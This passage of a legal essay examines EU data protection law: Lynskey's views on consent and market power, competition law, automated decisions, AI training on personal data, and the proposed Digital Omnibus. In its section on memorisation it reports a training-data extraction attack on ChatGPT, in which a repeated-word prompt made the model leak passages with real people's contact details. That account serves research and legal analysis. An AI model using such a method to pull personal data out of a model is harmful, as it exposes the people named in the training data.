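A German court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* on 4 July 2023. (Facebook had renamed itself Meta.) According to the Court's press release, reposted by IEU Monitoring, users can validly consent even when a company is dominant. But dominance may limit their freedom of choice and create a clear imbalance, so it is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely. The company has to prove that they did. The Court also held that users must be able to keep using the service if they refuse processing that it does not need. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

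This is close to what follows from the student's case, and it brings Lynskey's concern about market structure into the law of consent. However, a commentary in the journal *European Papers*, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), describes the Court's analysis of the GDPR as mostly a helpful restatement, less innovative than its treatment of competition law.

The remark about a fee led Meta to offer European users a choice, from November 2023, between accepting personalised advertising and paying a subscription, at first from 9.99 euros a month. Lynskey's objection to property rights seems to apply here too, since richer people can more easily pay to avoid tracking. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta 200 million euros over this model under the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest platforms, because Meta had not given users an equivalent alternative that was less personalised. Meta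 then committed to offering a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

Guggenberger (2024), in *Consent as Friction*, argues that the 2023 ruling may have made valid consent too difficult to obtain and too insecure to rely on for companies that depend on personalised advertising. On this view, consent is most useful as an obstacle to processing, whether or not it gives people more control. So far Meta has changed the choices it offers but kept its business model.

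### From consent to competition law

If the structure of the market affects whether consent is free, data protection law depends partly on competition authorities' decisions. In later work, Lynskey made three proposals based on this.

Lynskey's first proposal was that competition authorities should count data protection as part of consumer welfare, the standard they use to judge whether conduct harms customers. For example, two free messaging apps may compete by promising to collect little data. If one buys the other, the price stays at zero, but users can lose the better privacy terms. This proposal fits within ordinary competition law, but it does little where companies were not already competing over privacy.

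Her second proposal would fill that gap. Many countries review media mergers for their effect on diversity of opinion as well as competition. Lynskey wants a similar, separate review of how data-driven mergers affect data protection. Her 2020 article, *Delivering Data Protection*, gives an idea of the scale of the task: between 2008 and 2018, Google acquired 168 companies, Facebook 71 and Amazon 60.

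She also wants regulators in the different fields to cooperate. The Court required something similar in the 2023 ruling. A competition authority investigating an abuse of dominance may find that a company has breached the GDPR, but it must take account of any decision or investigation by the data protection authority.

Lynskey does not expect competition law to solve the problem. She said in 2018 that it prohibits companies from abusing dominance but not from becoming dominant, and that separating Facebook from WhatsApp by regulation would require new legislation. In *Grappling with "Data Power"* (2019) she suggests that data protection law itself should place a "special responsibility" on companies with great power over data, like the one competition law places on dominant firms. This would shift some of the burden from users to the companies best able to carry it.

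LSE says this research influenced policy. In September 2016 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions, published an opinion on enforcing fundamental rights in the age of big data. The opinion cited Lynskey's work and recommended using data protection standards to identify harms in merger cases. She later gave evidence to a House of Lords committee, which used it to support recommending that the government consider a public-interest test for data-driven mergers. LSE also reports that the Commission mentioned data protection once in its 2014 decision on Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp and 26 times in its 2016 decision on Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn.

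LSE, which then employed Lynskey, wrote this account for a national exercise that rewards universities for the impact of their research. The version Lynskey published under her own name in 2022 is almost the same text, so it does not independently confirm the claims. The citation and the use of her evidence are specific links between her work and official documents. The count of mentions is much weaker evidence, because the two mergers involved different companies and markets, the EU had adopted the GDPR in the meantime, and LSE does not show that the officials who wrote the LinkedIn decision relied on her research.

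### Rules that do not depend on choice

Some scholars conclude that data protection law should not centre on individual control. Bietti argues that the emphasis on consent shifts the work of regulation onto users and serves the industry, because companies can claim that users agreed to whatever the companies do. Even perfectly informed users would accept Google's terms if they had no alternative. She would make more use of the parts of the GDPR that bind companies regardless of consent, such as the duty to design systems that process only necessary data.

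*Beyond consent*, an article from 2016, turns to consumer law, partly because privacy law balances competing interests and gives courts few simple rules. *What makes personal data processing by social networking services permissible* argues on philosophical grounds for a similar change, in which regulators would stop trying to ensure autonomous consent and instead ensure that people face options they will use to advance their own and common interests. For the student with the football club, this would mean regulating what the network may offer before asking whether the student understood it.

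These criticisms count against treating consent as sufficient, but individual control still has a role. The student may still want to correct a false entry or object to a particular use, and no regulator knows how the student wants to present themselves at home. Rules on companies are better suited to reducing asymmetries, while individual rights are better suited to protecting personality. Lynskey's two purposes may therefore need different legal tools, although she presents control as serving both.

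Lynskey herself moved towards rules on companies in *Delivering Data Protection*. She calls the general principles in Article 5 of the GDPR a potent but little-used resource for changing business models. They include fairness and data minimisation, the rule that controllers may process only the data they need for their purpose. In 2011 the Irish regulator concluded that it could not require Facebook to provide a free service to members who opted out of the means of funding it. Lynskey accepts that such a service may need some data, but asks how much. She warns that data protection could legitimise exploitative practices if regulators don't apply the principles.

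Whether data are necessary depends largely on how a court defines the purpose. *Planet49* concerned an online lottery whose players had to accept marketing from at least 30 companies. Advocate General Szpunar reasoned in 2019 that the purpose of the lottery was to "sell" personal data, so the data were necessary for taking part. On that reasoning, a company could justify collecting almost any data by defining its business as data collection. The Court did not rule on the point.

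The Court came closer in October 2024, in another case against Meta, brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. It held that data minimisation forbids a social network from targeting advertising with all the personal data it has gathered, without any time limit or distinction between types of data. Lynskey had hoped for this kind of use of Article 5, which does not require users to read or refuse anything. But the Court did not specify how long a company may keep data or how much it may use, and left national courts to decide what is proportionate.

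## How the argument applies to AI systems

Lynskey's book came out seven years before ChatGPT, so it makes no argument about today's generative AI, software that learns from huge collections of text or images to produce new ones. Later readers have to infer what the book implies for such systems. Lynskey did discuss automated decisions in her 2014 article, *Deconstructing Data Protection*, and returned to them in 2019.

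### The applicant with the old degree

Article 15 of the 1995 Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied only if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected the person, and if the processing evaluated something about them, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The Directive made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15, dropped the evaluation requirement and added an exception for explicit consent. A company that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

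In Lynskey's example, an employer uses software to reject all applicants over 30, or all those whose degrees are more than ten years old. She argued that discrimination becomes harder when a human has to pay attention to the decision.

The rule about degrees doesn't mention age. It rejects a 33-year-old who graduated at 22 and accepts a 50-year-old who graduated at 45, but most people it rejects will be older. EU equality law restricts both rules unless the employer can justify them. A recruiter who reads the rejected applications might notice that almost nobody over 35 gets through, and might refuse to apply the rule or later testify about it.

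But human recruiters also discriminate. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to American employers. CVs with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

A fixed rule in software can also be easier to prove than a recruiter's prejudice. According to the US agency that sued it, the tutoring company iTutorGroup had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant reapplied with the same details except a later date of birth, and the company offered an interview. It settled in 2023 for $365,000.

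Whether Lynskey's claim holds depends on what the human sees. Many systems now rank job applicants by patterns learned from earlier hiring. A recruiter who receives the top twenty out of a thousand never sees the rest, and a score of 41 out of 100 doesn't show that an old degree lowered it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require. The claim seems right for a recruiter who reads rejected applications and can overturn the rejections, but doubtful for one who only signs off a list.

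Discrimination by a ranking system often shows up only in aggregate results. An employer who wants to check those results for ethnic bias needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR generally bans it from processing. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report that Amazon, Apple and Microsoft supported, welcomes a change to the EU's AI Act that allows such checks on all AI systems where they are strictly necessary. So preventing discrimination sometimes requires more processing of sensitive data, which a theory built on individual control does not easily accommodate.

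### When a score counts as a decision

The company that calculates a score and the company that acts on it are often different, and each can say that the other made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weighting secret and said that its customers made the lending decisions. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency would escape Article 22, and the lender could not explain the calculation because it had never seen it.

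In *SCHUFA*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, although the legislature had called it a right. In *GC*, a case on search engines, the Court had instead made a prohibition depend on a request. The *SCHUFA* reading protects people who never learn that software was used to make a decision about them. It also fits Lynskey's emphasis on human attention, since a lender cannot avoid the rule just by having a clerk approve a decision the score has already determined. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells scores that rate job applicants might itself be making the decision, though *SCHUFA* concerned only credit.

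In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had actually used their data to reach the result. Explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

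This could help the applicant in Lynskey's example. If she learns that a more recent degree would have got her an interview, she has some initial evidence for an age discrimination claim. But she has to ask for that information, and most rejected applicants have no reason to suspect discrimination.

A separate directive with a similar rule governs the police. In *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* (2019), Lynskey calls the protection against predictive policing "precarious". Data protection law may not apply at all to software that marks a few streets as likely places for burglary, because the software may not process data about any identifiable person. Yet police may then stop the residents of those streets more often. Where the law does apply, she argues, police can easily sidestep the ban on automated decisions. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned predicting that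 a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but police could similarly avoid this ban by basing the prediction partly on other information.

### A forum post in a language model

Training a generative model involves no decision about anyone in particular, so Article 22 of the GDPR is of little use. Suppose a nurse's brother mentioned her depression on a public forum in 2014, using her full name, and an AI company's crawler copies the page ten years later. The GDPR normally requires the company to tell her, but it makes an exception if informing people individually would take disproportionate effort, and she can hardly object to copying she hasn't heard about.

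The company cannot ask millions of strangers for consent either, so it will usually rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis that allows processing unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that this basis can cover AI training. The company must have a lawful and specific interest, such as developing a chatbot to assist users, and must show that it could not achieve this with less intrusive processing. It must then weigh the effects on people, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. In 2014 the brother presumably expected other forum members to read his post, but not a company to train a language model on it. The Board suggests measures that may help the company pass this last test, such as leaving out certain websites or letting people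 opt out before training without giving reasons.

In May 2025 a higher court in Cologne applied the test to Meta, which was about to train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The court refused a consumer group an urgent injunction. It accepted Meta's legitimate interest, partly because users could object in advance or make their posts private. For sensitive data about third parties, it followed *GC* and held that the ban applies only after a request, which puts the burden on someone like the nurse, who may not have an account.

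Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model itself contains personal data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make it better at predicting the next word. It doesn't create a file on any individual. Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in July 2024 that language models therefore store no personal data. Five months later, the European Data Protection Board took the view that this depends on the model, and that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

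The evidence favours the EDPB. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually produced passages from its training data instead, some with real people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages for about 200 dollars. Models do not memorise everything they are trained on, so the nurse's case would depend on tests of the particular model.

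Her rights therefore work best before training, when the company can show her the post, take it out of the dataset and respect her objection, provided that it can find the post. After training, removing the post from the dataset protects her only in later models. To remove its influence from the existing model, the company would have to retrain it or use techniques that remove the effect of particular data, and it is hard to verify that these have worked. CERRE sees a structural mismatch between the right to erasure, which depends on data that someone can identify and remove, and models, which spread what they have learned across their parameters. The think tank concludes that developers must build compliance into a model's design.

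A company can also filter what the model produces. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, the name of an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a convicted criminal. Such a filter hides the false statement without removing it from the model, and it affects everyone else called Brian Hood. Sometimes a false statement has no source to delete. ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had murdered two of his sons, and mixed this false claim with correct details about his family. In 2025 he complained to the Norwegian regulator that OpenAI had breached its duty to keep personal data accurate.

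That duty, like fairness and data minimisation, applies whether or not the person concerned asks for anything. Under Opinion 28/2024, regulators who find that a company trained a model unlawfully can fine the company, or order it to erase part of the dataset or even the model. A company that uses someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. But if a model really is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the training was unlawful. A regulator would then have to act against the training itself. These powers fit Lynskey's later emphasis on controllers' duties.

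Developers may also avoid using real people's data by generating artificial data with similar statistical properties. In *Synthetic data* (2024), Michal Gal and Lynskey examine how this affects competition, privacy and data quality. Synthetic data can help firms that lack large datasets of their own, but it does not remove every privacy concern. If a developer generates artificial patient records from real ones, an insurer can still use the patterns in them to judge an applicant whose data was in neither set. That kind of harm is hard to address under a law that applies only to personal data.

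### Who is able to identify the person

Developers can also replace names with codes (pseudonymisation). *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, concerned whether such coded data is still personal data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the Board could link the codes to people. Several of those people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

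The Court held that the comments, as personal opinions, necessarily related to the people who wrote them. But coded data are personal data for a recipient like Deloitte only if the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify those people. The Board could identify them, so it had to tell them about Deloitte when it collected the comments, even if the data were not personal data for Deloitte.

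The ruling complicates Lynskey's claim that data protection covers more types of data than privacy does, because the law can apply to one company's use of a file but not to another company's use of the same file. A hospital that sells coded records to an AI developer must still inform its patients, but the developer may have no duties to them if it cannot realistically identify them.

### The Digital Omnibus

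In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The package would also confirm legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI, with an unconditional right to object, and allow leftover sensitive data in training sets. A change to Article 22 would allow automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a human could have made them. This change bears most directly on Lynskey's example, because the fact that a recruiter could have read the applications would no longer be enough to make an employer's software unnecessary.

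Supporters mainly want legal certainty. CERRE argues that confirming legitimate interests as a legal basis would remove doubts that have held back European AI, although it criticises vague terms such as the "operation" of AI. It opposes changing the definition of personal data because that would alter the scope of a fundamental right. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, told a conference in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

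The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition in February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The two bodies also thought the AI provision unnecessary and, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, wanted a clearer right to object and more transparency if lawmakers kept it. In comments to the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia objected that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

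Early in 2026, the member states' first draft in the Council dropped the changes to the definition and to Article 22. EDRi, a digital rights network, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the member states also rejected the provision on AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They restored that provision in the position they agreed on 21 October.

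The October position leaves the definition of personal data unchanged but adds an article on pseudonymisation, described in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Coded data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people they describe, but passing them to someone who can would again count as processing personal data. This is closer to the Court's approach than the Commission's definition was. Companies could not deliberately collect sensitive data under the exception for AI training. They would have to delete any sensitive data they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

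Max Schrems, whose group noyb campaigns for data protection, calls the AI provision a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb's *AI* (2026) objects that companies would automatically have an overriding interest in using any data they hold, and that the supposed safeguards already exist. The first objection seems overstated, since Cornelißen explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The second is stronger, because the Council refers to the existing right to object, under which people must generally give reasons relating to their own situation, while the Commission had proposed an unconditional right.

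The proposal would also make it easier for companies to refuse requests for access to data. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the package weakens workers' data rights. Turki also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. In one such case, in 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of decisions to block drivers was hardly more than symbolic. Without access to the data, the drivers could not have tested whether anyone had really reviewed the decisions.

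The GDPR changes were still a proposal in December 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the amendments to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed alongside them, received final approval in June. Parliament has yet to adopt a position on the GDPR part, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. McGrath hoped for a position in the first quarter of 2027, but Kai Zenner, an adviser in Parliament, expected it to take until after February. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split.
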